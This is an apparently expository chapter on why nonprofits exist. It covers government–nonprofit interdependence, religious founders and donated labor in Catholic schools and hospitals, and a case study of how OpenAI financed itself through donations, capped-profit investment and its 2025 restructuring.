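Lester Salamon objected that government is more often a partner of nonprofits than a substitute for them. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, report that by the late 1980s American nonprofits received four times as much support from government as from private giving. In countries such as Germany, Belgium and Ireland, nonprofits employed 10% to 15% of the labor force and got 60% to 70% of their funding from government. American governments have funded private institutions since colonial times, when Massachusetts supported Harvard College with a tax on corn. In 1898, New York City gave private charities 60% of what it spent on the care of prisoners and the poor.

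Salamon's alternative is often called *interdependence theory*. A few determined people can start a charity, whereas government has to gather information, persuade officials and pass laws before it can act, so nonprofits often respond to a problem first. But they seldom raise enough money to solve it, and donations are often scarcest where people need them most. Charities may also help some groups and neglect others, give recipients no right to assistance, and rely on volunteers without professional training.

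Government can make up for much of this because it can raise taxes, set standards and give people a legal right to help. Nonprofits are often smaller and more flexible, and may already have staff and buildings. It can therefore make sense for government to fund a service and for nonprofits to deliver it.

The gap between Salamon and Weisbrod is narrower than Salamon and Toepler suggest. Weisbrod's 1972 paper predicts that nonprofits would respond before government, although Salamon and Toepler write that he did not conclude this. The paper also explains why a majority might vote to subsidize nonprofits, but its model less easily explains why government would pay most of the cost. In the example, if government paid a 70% subsidy for the tenth acre, voter 4 would pay $70 for a benefit worth $60, so the proposal would lose.

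Matsunaga, Yamauchi and Okuyama (2010), in *What Determines the Size of the Nonprofit Sector?*, defend Weisbrod in another way. They argue that a government running a single, uniform service will struggle to satisfy people who want different things, so it may spend less on its own service and pay several nonprofits to provide different versions. They call this *complementary financing*. On this view, government grants to nonprofits are a response to government failure rather than evidence against it.

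Drawing on earlier work by J. J. Corbin, they argue that a proper test has to check both whether nonprofits are larger where the population is more diverse and whether they are smaller where government spends more on providing the same services itself. Many studies have tested only the effect of diversity.

Studies of nonprofits must distinguish services that government runs from services that it only pays for. Suppose two cities each spend $10 million a year on homeless shelters. One runs its own shelters, and the other gives the money to charities. The second city will have a much larger nonprofit sector, but a study that measures only total government spending would miss the difference.

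Salamon's own tests compared countries, eight in a 1998 study with Anheier and 22 in a 2000 study with other colleagues. The later study found that nonprofits employed a larger share of workers in countries where government supplied more of their revenue, but not in countries with more religious diversity. Part of the link with government revenue may be arithmetic. If nonprofits earn $50 million from donors and fees, and government adds another $50 million, the sector doubles in size and government's share of its revenue rises from zero to 50%. The link also does not show why government chose to fund nonprofits.

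Matsunaga and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same project, looking separately at nonprofits in health and education. They concluded that Salamon's team had rejected Weisbrod's theory too readily. But they had only 44 observations, so their analysis does not settle the question either.

American studies have mostly supported Salamon. Lecy and Van Slyke (2013), in *Nonprofit Sector Growth and Density*, studied nonprofits that provided human services, such as shelters and job training, in metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2003. They separated government grants from private donations, which American tax data usually combine, and found that government funding did more than private donations to increase the number of nonprofits. This result fits poorly with Weisbrod's original account, in which dissatisfied citizens provide most of the money. Salamon's theory predicts it, but so does complementary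 financing.

Paarlberg and Zuhlke (2019), in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested whether government funding links diversity to the size of the nonprofit sector, a step most earlier studies had skipped. If government failure explains why diverse places have more nonprofits, diversity should reduce government funding, and lower funding should enlarge the nonprofit sector. They found instead that diversity was associated with larger government, which was associated with a larger nonprofit sector, though the results depended on the type of good. This finding is better evidence against Weisbrod than a weak correlation between diversity and nonprofits, because it contradicts his proposed mechanism.

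Weisbrod's theory also implies that religious groups, which often start charities, have less reason to do so where government already meets people's needs. Subedi and Liu (2024), in *Religious Environments, Governments, and the Density of Nonprofit Organizations*, followed American localities over time and found more nonprofits, both religious and secular, where religion was more active. But this link was stronger where government had a larger presence. The most likely reason is that government gives religious founders money and work, although places with larger governments may also suit nonprofits for other reasons.

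Recent cuts to federal grants in the United States could provide a more direct test. The opinion article *The New Era for Nonprofits* (American Enterprise, 2025) describes the collapse of a system in which the federal government had relied on nonprofits for six decades. By August 2025 the Trump administration had begun to review and cancel grants. *Nonprofits Are Becoming Taxpayer-Financed Instruments of Government* (Salmon, 2025), which opposes government funding of nonprofits, puts that funding at almost a third of their revenue.

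Weisbrod's model predicts that donors will replace some of the lost money. If the seven-voter town cut its parks from eight acres to six, voters 5, 6 and 7 would value each lost acre at more than $700 and could gain by paying for both acres. Salamon and Toepler's argument implies that donations would fall well short of the loss, especially in poor areas, and that many nonprofits would have to shrink or close.

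## Schools and hospitals founded by religious groups

Unmet demand for a public good leads to a nonprofit only if someone founds one. Supply-side theories therefore focus on who is willing to found nonprofits and where such people are common. The best-studied founders are religious groups, which have started schools and hospitals in much of the world. Places with many religious founders also tend to have many parents who want religious schools, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Some of the best evidence that supply matters comes from the United States, where Catholic schools have lost nearly all their unpaid teachers and about two-thirds of their pupils since the 1960s.

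### Who founds nonprofits

Dennis Young wrote *If Not for Profit, for What?* in 1983 (reissued as Young, 2013) to explain where nonprofits come from, since earlier theories had mostly explained why people want them. The book describes ten types of founder, which Young drew from his own case studies and from earlier research on managers and officials.

| Type of founder | Main reward |
|---|---|
| Architect | Building an organization that works well |
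| Poet | Putting a creative idea into practice |
| Professional | Respect from others in the same profession |
| Believer | Advancing a cause |
| Searcher | Finding a role that suits them |
| Independent | Having no boss |
| Conserver | Saving an organization they care about |
| Controller | Feeling in control of other people |
| Player | Fame and the excitement of power |
| Income seeker | Wealth |

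Most real founders are a mixture of Young's types. Young used the types to predict which industries and legal forms people would choose, and concluded that nonprofits attract relatively many professionals, believers, searchers and independents.

Other researchers call believers, whether religious or secular, *ideological entrepreneurs*. Believers are unusually persistent and may work for the same cause for decades, whereas a searcher who finds a satisfying job may never start anything again. One of Young's examples of a believer is Thomas Scherman, who founded an orchestra to play rare and neglected music and subsidized it from his own fortune.

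The list has ten types, so almost any founder will fit one of them after the fact. It helps explain nonprofits' market share only if researchers can predict where a particular type will be common.

### Why religious groups found schools

The economist Estelle James argued that religious groups often provide services to win new members and keep the ones they have. According to *Social Origins of Civil Society* (Salamon and Anheier, 1998), her theory predicts that nonprofits will be most developed where several faiths compete for members, and that the effect will be strongest in education. Schools are well suited to winning and keeping members because they reach children whose beliefs are still forming.

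In 1884, when many public schools had pupils read from a Protestant Bible, America's Catholic bishops told parishes to build a Catholic school near every church within two years. Many parishes never managed to, but the schools that opened became the largest private school system in the country.

Milton Friedman asked why someone with a charitable aim would not run an ordinary company and give away the profits. James's argument is also part of the answer to that question. A church that owned a profitable shoe factory could pay for poor children to attend school, but it would not choose their teachers or what they learned. If the church wants to pass on its faith, it has to run the school itself or find someone who shares its beliefs to run it.

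Salamon and Anheier also predicted from the theory that nonprofits should rely more on private giving where religious competition is stronger. But gifts do not seem to pay for most schooling anywhere. In the eight countries Salamon and Anheier studied, the largest source of income for nonprofit education and research was fees in four and government money in the other four. Believers may use gifts to open a school, but they usually need other income to keep it running.

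### Why believers prefer the nonprofit form

A church could still run its schools as a for-profit company. Susan Rose-Ackerman, who introduced the idea of the ideological entrepreneur into the economics of nonprofits, gave several reasons why such founders would prefer a nonprofit. Aligica and Harwick summarize them in *Revisiting Theories of Nonprofit Entrepreneurship*.

One reason is that an ideological founder wants managers and teachers who share the founder's beliefs, because they will teach as the founder wishes without much supervision. These employees may also accept lower pay if they know that no owner is profiting from their sacrifice. The wages they give up are a kind of gift, so they count as donations ($D$) when the founder chooses between legal forms.

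Another reason is that parents often cannot tell which kind of teaching works best, so they look for a school with a clear philosophy, such as Montessori or Catholicism. In Rose-Ackerman's words, "Customers are buying reified ideology." Parents may doubt the sincerity of an owner who profits from the philosophy, so a founder who gives up the profit is more convincing. This resembles contract failure, but the parents are relying on the founder's beliefs as well as honesty.

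Ideological founders also lose little by giving up profit, because money was not their main aim. Rose-Ackerman therefore expected that even fairly small tax or regulatory advantages would lead them to choose the nonprofit form.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Rational Nonprofit Entrepreneurship*, give another reason for founders to choose nonprofit status, one that does not depend on religion or on buyers who cannot judge quality. Suppose a founder has put $100,000 into a free clinic that they own. If a neighbor gives $20,000, the founder can withdraw $20,000 and leave the clinic no better off. Neighbors who expect this will give little or nothing. If the clinic is a nonprofit, the nondistribution constraint prevents the founder from withdrawing the money, so the gift makes the clinic larger. In their model, a founder who wants the service to exist is better off accepting this constraint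 whenever other people are willing to contribute.

Other considerations can outweigh these reasons for preferring a nonprofit. Founders with a strong sense of mission may still choose a for-profit company, as Anthropic's founders did.

### Private schools in the Netherlands and Japan

James tested her ideas in *Why is there proportionately more enrollment in private schools in some countries?* (James, 1993) by comparing the share of students in private schools across countries. She regarded most of these schools as nonprofits, and she tried to explain two patterns in the shares.

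Among countries at a similar stage of development, the private share of students varied widely, and James attributed this mainly to cultural diversity, especially in religion. The private share of secondary students was also generally higher in developing countries than in rich ones, which James thought was due to low public spending. Families with many children can afford to invest only a little in each, so in her model they favor spending little on public secondary schools. Students who would have preferred a public school must then attend a private one. Her regressions were consistent with both explanations, including when she estimated public spending and the private share together.

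Private schooling in the Netherlands grew out of religious differences. Dutch law gives people the right to found schools and organize teaching as they wish, and the government funds public and private schools equally. According to *Private Education Provision and Public Finance*, private boards run almost 70% of Dutch schools. Catholic and Protestant groups founded most of these schools. Equal funding for primary schools dates from a constitutional settlement in 1917, when private schools had less than half of primary pupils. Their share rose to around 70% over roughly the next two decades.

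Because the government paid, Dutch founders needed only enough parents and the will to open a school, not rich donors, share capital or a tax advantage. The rapid growth after 1917 therefore suggests that willing founders, and parents who wanted their schools, already existed and had been held back by a lack of money.

The Dutch schools have also survived a decline in the religious belief that led people to found them. By the late 2010s, fewer than half of Dutch adults belonged to a religious group, but the private share of schools had hardly changed. Some parents may now choose these schools for reasons other than religion. *Private Education Provision and Public Finance* finds that attending a private school raised scores in mathematics, reading and science.

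Japan has a large private education sector without the same religious divisions. James applied her theory to Japan in *The private nonprofit provision of education* (1986). According to SPICE's *Japanese Education*, almost 90% of students attend public schools through ninth grade, when compulsory education ends, but over 29% of high school students attend private ones. Kawaguchi reports in *A perspective and issues of school corporation studies* that the private share at universities is 80%. The private share is therefore largest at the levels where the state does not provide a place for everyone.

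That pattern fits unmet demand better than competition between faiths. It also suggests that religious founders matter less when customers will pay the full cost. Japan's private schools depend on tuition, and the law generally requires nonprofit school corporations to run them, so almost anyone who wants to open a university to meet demand has to found a nonprofit.

### One correlation with two explanations

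The link between religious diversity and nonprofits is among the stronger results in Lu's review of the research on Weisbrod's theory. But religious diversity should increase both the demand for different kinds of schools and the number of groups willing to found them, so the result supports James's theory equally well.

The problem is easy to see in a simple equation. Suppose that one more unit of religious diversity adds $a$ units of unmet demand and $b$ willing founders. Each unit of unmet demand raises the nonprofit share by $c$, and each founder raises it by $d$. A study that compares diversity with the nonprofit share then estimates

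$$\beta = ac + bd.$$

A positive $\beta$ could come entirely from demand ($bd = 0$), entirely from founders ($ac = 0$), or from both. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of $\beta$ but does not separate the two parts. James listed both demand and founders as consequences of religious diversity.

Unmet demand and the supply of founders may not be separate in practice. In the 2013 preface to his book, Young notes that some later researchers think unmet demand creates founders, because people start their own services when existing ones fail them. A parent who cannot find a suitable Islamic school and opens one is part of both the demand and the supply. Supply-side theorists also accept that founders need someone to serve, so nonprofits depend on both. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the number of nonprofits changes when the supply of founders changes and demand does not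 than to ask which one explains nonprofits.

### Attempts to separate demand from founders

In *The Implementation of Social Policy through the Nonprofit Sector*, Tavares and Rodrigues included both explanations in one analysis of 278 municipalities in mainland Portugal. They counted the nonprofits registered in 2010 and the people who used them, for five services: day care, nursing homes, home care, leisure centers and care for homeless people.

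Demand mattered largely as Weisbrod would expect. Municipalities with more old people had more nonprofit nursing homes and home care, and those with larger populations and more foreign residents generally had more nonprofits. On the supply side, nonprofits in all five services had more users where people reported larger donations on their tax returns. For day care, $1,000 more in donations was associated with eight more users. The link between donations and the number of organizations was weaker and not statistically significant for three of the services.

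The study found less support for James's theory. The number of nonprofits was not significantly related to religious practice, measured by the share of weddings that were Catholic. But James's prediction concerns competition between faiths, and almost all religious Portuguese are Catholic, so the study could compare only more and less devout places. Catholic charities called *misericórdias* have also existed in Portugal since the fifteenth century, so their locations may reflect where people were devout long ago.

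Tavares and Rodrigues had no direct measure of people willing to found nonprofits, so they used the number of new for-profit firms. Places with more of these firms generally had fewer nonprofits. They suggest that the two sectors compete for a limited number of entrepreneurs. The for-profits could equally have been taking the nonprofits' customers, or some other difference between places could explain both numbers. Donations are also an imperfect measure of supply, because people may give more where they see more need. The study shows that demand alone does not explain the number of nonprofits, but it provides little evidence about founders.

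In the nineteenth century, the Catholic Church resisted the spread of state schooling and opened its own schools. It had less reason to do so where Catholicism was the state religion, because it could influence what state schools taught. Falck and Woessmann (2010) used this history in *School Competition and Students' Entrepreneurial Intentions*, a study of whether private schooling makes students more likely to plan on starting a business. Countries that had many Catholics in 1900 but no Catholic state religion tend to have more private schooling today.

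Falck and Woessmann also allowed for how many Catholics each country has now, so demand from present-day Catholic parents can't fully explain the link. This suggests that what the church did more than a century ago still affects the private share. But Catholic parents in 1900 may have wanted those schools as much as the bishops did, so the study is better at separating past causes from present ones than at separating the influence of founders from that of parents.

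In the 1970s, the Indonesian government built about 61,000 primary schools. Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025), in *Religion, Education, and the State*, found that Islamic schools entered the same markets as the new state schools. If private schools existed only because the state supplied too few places, their founders should have avoided those areas. The Islamic schools funded their entry through informal taxation, meaning contributions that a community expects of its members but no law requires. In the 2020 version of the paper, Bazzi and colleagues also report that Islamic schools responded by teaching more religion.

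James's theory predicts this of founders who fear losing members. A shortage of school places is a much weaker explanation, although some parents may have wanted an alternative to state education. Demand still strongly affected which schools filled up. Primary pupils moved toward the state schools, while Islamic schools grew by taking in the rising number of students who wanted secondary education, and religious education increased overall.

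Sweden and Milwaukee both began to give public money to private schools in the early 1990s, based on similar arguments about choice and competition. Large for-profit companies opened most of the new schools in Sweden, while small nonprofit schools run by religious communities came to dominate Milwaukee's program. Public money gave parents more choice in both places, but the founders who were ready to open schools were different. Sweden, unlike Milwaukee, also requires teaching at publicly funded schools to be nonreligious, which removes much of a church's reason for opening one.

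The evidence makes it likely that the supply of founders affects how many nonprofits there are and what kind of services they offer. None of these studies shows how large this effect is compared with the effect of demand.

### Workers who accept less pay

Believers also help nonprofits survive by working for less than they could earn elsewhere, which economists call *donated labor*. Ghatak, in Powell and Bromley, thinks attracting committed employees may be a key reason nonprofits are effective. He cites Anne Preston (1989) and his own work with Timothy Besley (2005).

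Preston found that managers and professionals at nonprofits earned substantially less than similar people at for-profit firms, as one would expect if they were donating part of their labor. But the gap may also arise because nonprofits offer easier hours or hire people who would earn less anywhere. Using data from the 1990 census, Laura Leete later found almost no average gap between people in the same occupations and industries. People therefore don't accept lower pay just because their employer is a nonprofit. Nonprofits should save the most on wages where staff care strongly about a particular mission.

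Besley and Ghatak's model shows how such a match between worker and mission can reduce costs. In a simplified version, a worker chooses how much effort to make, and effort $e$ is the probability that a project succeeds. The worker receives a bonus $b$ for success and also values the success itself at $\theta$. If effort costs the worker $e^2/2$, their best choice is

$$e = b + \theta.$$

An employer who values success at $\pi$ gains $\pi - b$ each time the worker succeeds, and so chooses $b$ to maximize $(\pi - b)(b + \theta)$. As long as $\theta$ is smaller than $\pi$, the best bonus is

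$$b = \frac{\pi - \theta}{2}.$$

Suppose success is worth $80,000 to an employer. A worker who does not care about the mission is offered a $40,000 bonus for success and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who personally values success at $40,000 is offered a $20,000 bonus and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer gets better results from the worker who cares about the mission and pays that worker an average bonus of $12,000 instead of $16,000.

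A for-profit firm that hired the same believer would have the same advantage only if the believer were equally willing to work hard when an owner keeps the gains, which Rose-Ackerman doubted. In the model, an organization can also lose its cost advantage by changing its mission. If the worker does not care about the new mission, $\theta$ falls to zero, and the employer has to pay more for less effort.

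### Catholic sisters and Catholic schools

Catholic sisters were an extreme case of donated labor. They took a vow of poverty and gave their earnings to their religious order. Parishes typically paid the order a stipend far below the salary of a lay teacher (one outside the clergy and religious orders).

A hypothetical school has 300 pupils and ten teachers, nine of them sisters. If a sister costs the school $10,000 a year and a lay teacher $50,000, replacing all nine sisters with lay teachers adds $360,000 to its annual costs, or $1,200 per pupil. A school that had charged almost nothing would have to ask parents for that money while a nearby public school remained free.

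The number of Catholic sisters in the United States fell from about 180,000 in 1965 to 127,000 in 1980 and 80,000 in 2000, according to Georgetown University's Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate. By 2022 there were fewer than 40,000. Women had gained many other career options. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops from 1962 to 1965, had also taught that ordinary Catholics were called to holiness as much as sisters were, which may have made joining an order seem less special. Neither change had much to do with how many parents wanted a Catholic school, so the decline in sisters is a fairly good test of what happens when the supply of believers shrinks.

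According to the National Catholic Educational Association, sisters, priests and brothers made up about three-quarters of teachers at Catholic schools in 1960, about half in 1970 and less than a tenth in 2000. In the early 1960s, more than 5 million pupils attended nearly 13,000 Catholic schools. By 2024, about 1.7 million pupils attended fewer than 6,000.

Demand was falling too. Catholic families had fewer children, went to church less often and moved to suburbs that had few Catholic schools. But many schools that had once charged little or nothing came to charge thousands of dollars a year. Falling demand alone would have pushed schools to keep tuition low to compete for the remaining pupils, so the higher tuition suggests that supply was shrinking as well, though part of the increase came from teachers' pay rising everywhere. The economists Rania Gihleb and Osea Giuntella also concluded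 that the loss of sisters after the council raised Catholic schools' costs and contributed to closures.

Public money might have replaced the sisters' donated labor. Rhode Island supplemented the salaries of teachers at private schools, and Pennsylvania reimbursed private schools for part of the cost of teaching secular subjects. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down both programs, partly because the states would have had to keep checking that the teachers they paid were not teaching religion. The court upheld school vouchers in 2002, but by then Catholic schools had lost about half of their pupils.

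### Why Catholic hospitals survived

Sisters also ran most Catholic hospitals. According to the Catholic Health Association, a sister or priest was chief executive of 770 of the country's 796 Catholic hospitals in 1968 but only 8 of 636 in 2011. The number of hospitals fell by only a fifth, though almost all of their religious leaders had gone. Many other American hospitals closed or merged in the same period, so the loss of the sisters may not have caused even that decline.

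Hospitals were less vulnerable than schools to the loss of sisters because most hospital staff were already lay employees on ordinary wages. Replacing a sister who managed a hospital with a paid executive added little to a budget that covered hundreds of nurses, technicians and cleaners. Schools spent most of their money on teachers, and the sisters they were losing were teachers.

Hospitals could also pass on the extra cost. Medicare and Medicaid started just as the number of sisters began to fall, and private insurers already covered most working families. Medicare at first paid hospitals based on their costs, and even let them include the value of sisters' unpaid work. Catholic hospitals could legally take federal money, since the Supreme Court had allowed it for one in 1899. Patients with insurance could choose a Catholic hospital without paying much more than they would elsewhere, whereas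 parents who chose a Catholic school gave up a free place at a public one.

Trapped capital probably helped hospitals more as well, because a paid-off school building does not cover the payroll.

It is less certain how much of the religious mission survived. Catholic hospitals still follow directives from the bishops that forbid abortion and sterilization, but Hansmann and colleagues found that some religious hospitals gave up their religious status.

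In other countries, too, the nonprofit share of hospitals depends heavily on who pays for care. Nonprofits hold a negligible share of hospital beds in Britain but most of them in the Netherlands and Belgium, according to Eggleston. Religious and other charitable groups had founded hospitals in all three countries. Britain took over most of its charitable hospitals when it created the National Health Service in 1948, while the Dutch and Belgian systems continued to pay private nonprofits.

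### What a nonprofit built on belief needs to last

A nonprofit that relies on donated labor has to keep recruiting believers. An order of 1,000 sisters who each work for 40 years needs 25 new members a year to stay the same size. If nobody joins, it will still have about 750 working sisters after ten years and 500 after twenty. The order could therefore keep staffing its schools long after recruitment stopped, and by the time it ran short of teachers, it would have few young members to recruit others.

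Lay believers can take over some of the work of priests and sisters. In many countries, Catholic schools seem to cost less to run than public ones even where few priests or sisters remain. But lay teachers usually have rent to pay and may have children to support, so they cannot give up nearly as much of their pay as sisters did.

The organization also needs successors who share the founders' beliefs, or rules that hold them to those beliefs. A manager who joins later may resemble Young's conserver, who is loyal to the organization itself and may be willing to give up the founders' cause to save it in a crisis. Catholic sisters prepared for succession by moving many hospitals into new bodies that church law recognizes and lay people can lead. These bodies answer to church authorities, so the hospitals can remain Catholic with no sisters in charge. Legal continuity alone does not preserve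 belief, as shown by the Dutch schools that kept their legal form while the country became less religious.

Finally, the organization needs money it can accept without abandoning its beliefs. In 1905 Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million for college professors' pensions but excluded colleges controlled by a religious denomination. Several Protestant colleges cut their denominational ties so that their professors would qualify, which weakened the colleges' religious mission. Catholic Charities of Boston made the opposite choice in 2006, when it stopped arranging adoptions rather than follow a state rule that required it to consider same-sex couples.

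A religious school that gives up its religious teaching in return for funding can lose donated labor worth more than the funding. For example, if 30 teachers each accept $10,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because they believe in the school's mission, the school saves $300,000 a year. If a donor offers $200,000 a year on condition that the school drops its religious teaching, and the teachers then want normal salaries, accepting the offer will leave the school $100,000 a year worse off.

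## OpenAI: tax exemption, donations and the cost of computing

OpenAI's founders, like the religious groups that opened schools, started a nonprofit to advance a belief. They thought artificial intelligence might one day match people at almost every intellectual task, and they wanted it to benefit all of humanity. Donors paid for the first three years of research but never gave enough for the computing power the founders decided they needed. Tax exemption hardly helped, because a developer that loses money owes no income tax. The original nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, but a for-profit company under its control builds the AI.

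### Three years on donations

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding in December 2015, it reported $1 billion in commitments from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Amazon Web Services and others, and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Musk proposed announcing $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

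Most of the $1 billion committed to OpenAI never arrived. In a December post about its structure, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon also gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave at least $50 million each. The cash, credits and discounts total about $240 million, roughly a quarter of the commitments.

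The nonprofit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show when the gifts came in and how much it spent:

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| 2021 | under 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | under 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | under 0.01 | 7.8 |

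Donations roughly covered costs through 2018, but costs were growing quickly, mainly because of computing. The 2018 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing, 59% of the nonprofit's spending that year. Pay and benefits fell from 55% of spending in 2017 to 30% in 2018, though the nonprofit spent almost as much on them as before.

OpenAI's researchers were expensive to employ despite their belief in its mission, unlike Catholic sisters, whose belief had led them to work for little. In 2016 the nonprofit paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million, about a sixth of its total spending. He and others may still have turned down better offers.

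The nonprofit also depended on very few donors. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman later testified that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Another donor, Reid Hoffman, then covered salaries and running costs. OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million for 2018 but received just under $50 million, including $20 million pledged the year before. At the end of 2018, its assets exceeded its debts by only $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending.

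OpenAI says its founders realized in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take billions of dollars a year. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote to them that even several hundred million would not be enough. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he also acknowledged the founders' concern that donations could not pay for AGI, according to a filing quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. The two sides disagreed bitterly about what OpenAI should have done next, so their agreement on this point is fairly good evidence that the concern was real and not an excuse invented later.

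### Investors with a limit on their returns

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. Raising that much in donations would have taken 200 years at the rate of its best year, and the full $1 billion its backers had committed would have covered only a tenth of it.

Its solution that March was a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. If an investor puts in $I$ and their stake eventually earns $R$, then

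$$\text{investor receives } \min(R,\ 100I), \qquad \text{nonprofit receives } \max(R - 100I,\ 0).$$

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The nondistribution constraint applied only to profits above this cap, so it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it. Investors had to sign an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money.

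Investors accepted these terms. The company raised over $100 million in its first round, nearly as much as the nonprofit had raised in its first four years. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Much of the money OpenAI raised could therefore go back to Microsoft as payment for computing. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the $1 billion petty cash compared with what the company would need.

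Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company, and donations to the nonprofit nearly stopped. It received $1,611 in contributions in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Investors were supplying far larger sums, so OpenAI had little reason to ask for donations and donors had little reason to give. By 2024 the nonprofit paid no ordinary wages. It spent $7.7 million on programs that year, including $7.6 million on grants, according to OpenAI's tax return, Form 990.

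This broadly fits the market model in which for-profits supply what scarce donations cannot. If the nonprofit had kept its laboratory and gone on spending $51.5 million a year, as in 2018, its spending in 2025 would have been less than 0.3% of what the for-profit spent on research and development. Its share of such research would have fallen almost to zero even though its spending had stayed the same. The share would still have fallen substantially if donations had doubled every year after 2018, because they would have reached $6.4 billion in 2025, a third of the for-profit's research budget.

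But the nonprofit stopped doing research almost entirely, whereas the model would suggest that it stayed the same size while rivals grew. The model assumes founders who value every unit of output, but OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI and thought this required a minimum amount of money. To them, a laboratory with 1% of the necessary computing power was worth much less than 1% of one that could succeed. If donors cannot fund work at the smallest useful scale, founders like these will either give up or turn to investors, a choice that a nonprofit with a more modest aim would not face.

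### What tax exemption is worth to an AI developer

OpenAI's for-profit has had large losses, and so little or no income to tax. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published these figures from its audited accounts:

| | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Other operating costs | 4.7 | 14.8 |
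| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

OpenAI's costs other than research exceeded its revenue by about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025, so it would have made a loss even if it could not have deducted any research spending. Taxable profit differs from the profit in these accounts, but the losses are so large that exempting the whole company from income tax would probably have saved it nothing in either year.

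American tax law now makes the exemption less likely to gain importance once a developer's revenue exceeds its running costs. In July 2025 Congress let companies deduct the full cost of research done in the United States in the year they pay for it, instead of over five years as they had to from 2022 to 2024. The same law again let them immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, bought after January 19, 2025. Companies still have to spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years and the cost of most buildings over 39.

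Suppose a developer has $50 billion in revenue and $20 billion in running costs, and spends the remaining $30 billion on American research and new servers. Under the 2025 rules it can deduct all $30 billion at once, so it has no taxable income and would save nothing by being exempt. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it could deduct only $6 billion in the first year. It would then owe 21% of $24 billion, or just over $5 billion in tax. Hansmann's point about immediate deductions therefore applies especially well to a company that reinvests everything it earns.

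Immediate deduction mostly postpones tax, since a company that deducts the full cost of a server this year cannot deduct it again next year. But a developer whose spending keeps growing can keep postponing. It can also carry old losses forward to cancel up to 80% of its taxable income. A company with $20 billion in unused losses and a taxable profit of $10 billion would owe tax on only $2 billion, which would reduce its bill from $2.1 billion to $420 million. The exemption becomes very valuable only when a developer has used up its losses and earns more than it can reinvest, and by then it no longer has much trouble paying for computers.

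Exemption from sales and property tax could help even a developer that loses money. But for-profits get many of the same tax breaks. By 2025 more than thirty states offered sales tax exemptions for data centers, usually if the operator invested a minimum amount. Virginia, for example, generally required $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, but not nonprofit status. Local governments often reduce data centers' property tax as well.

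The property tax exemption also does little for a nonprofit that rents its computers. OpenAI's nonprofit had just $1.6 million of buildings and equipment at the end of 2018, after depreciation. At the 1.6% rate that Gentry and Penrod used for hospitals, the property tax would have been about $26,000, while OpenAI's cloud computing bill that year was $30.6 million. OpenAI was still renting computers in 2025, when it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, including $10.6 billion for research and development, which was nearly 350 times the nonprofit's 2018 cloud bill.

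Donors' tax deductions were probably worth more to the early OpenAI than its own tax exemption. If all $137 million in donations had come from people who could deduct their gifts at a 37% tax rate, they would have saved about $51 million. The real saving was smaller because some of the money came from foundations and other funds whose donors had already claimed a deduction. Even an unusually generous deduction would not have raised donations from $137 million to $10 billion.

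OpenAI had no surplus to tax, so in the founder's choice between legal forms, the tax saving $T$ was close to zero. Donations $D$ never exceeded $50 million a year, while the cost of doing without share capital, $K$, had grown to billions. The tax exemption helps hospitals offset that cost, but it could not help OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI removed the limit

OpenAI wanted investors in 2019 because it needed capital. People disagree more about whether that need also explains why the nonprofit later gave up its right to all profits above the caps.

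OpenAI argued in December 2024 that its rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. Investors were willing to provide it, but at this scale they wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who financed the mission. It proposed turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation that would issue ordinary shares and run the business by itself. The nonprofit would get shares and spend its money on charity in areas such as health, education and science.

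That plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI reversed this part in May 2025, and in October it completed a restructuring that removed the caps but kept the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could have blocked the change, but they let it proceed after negotiating conditions. The Foundation received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

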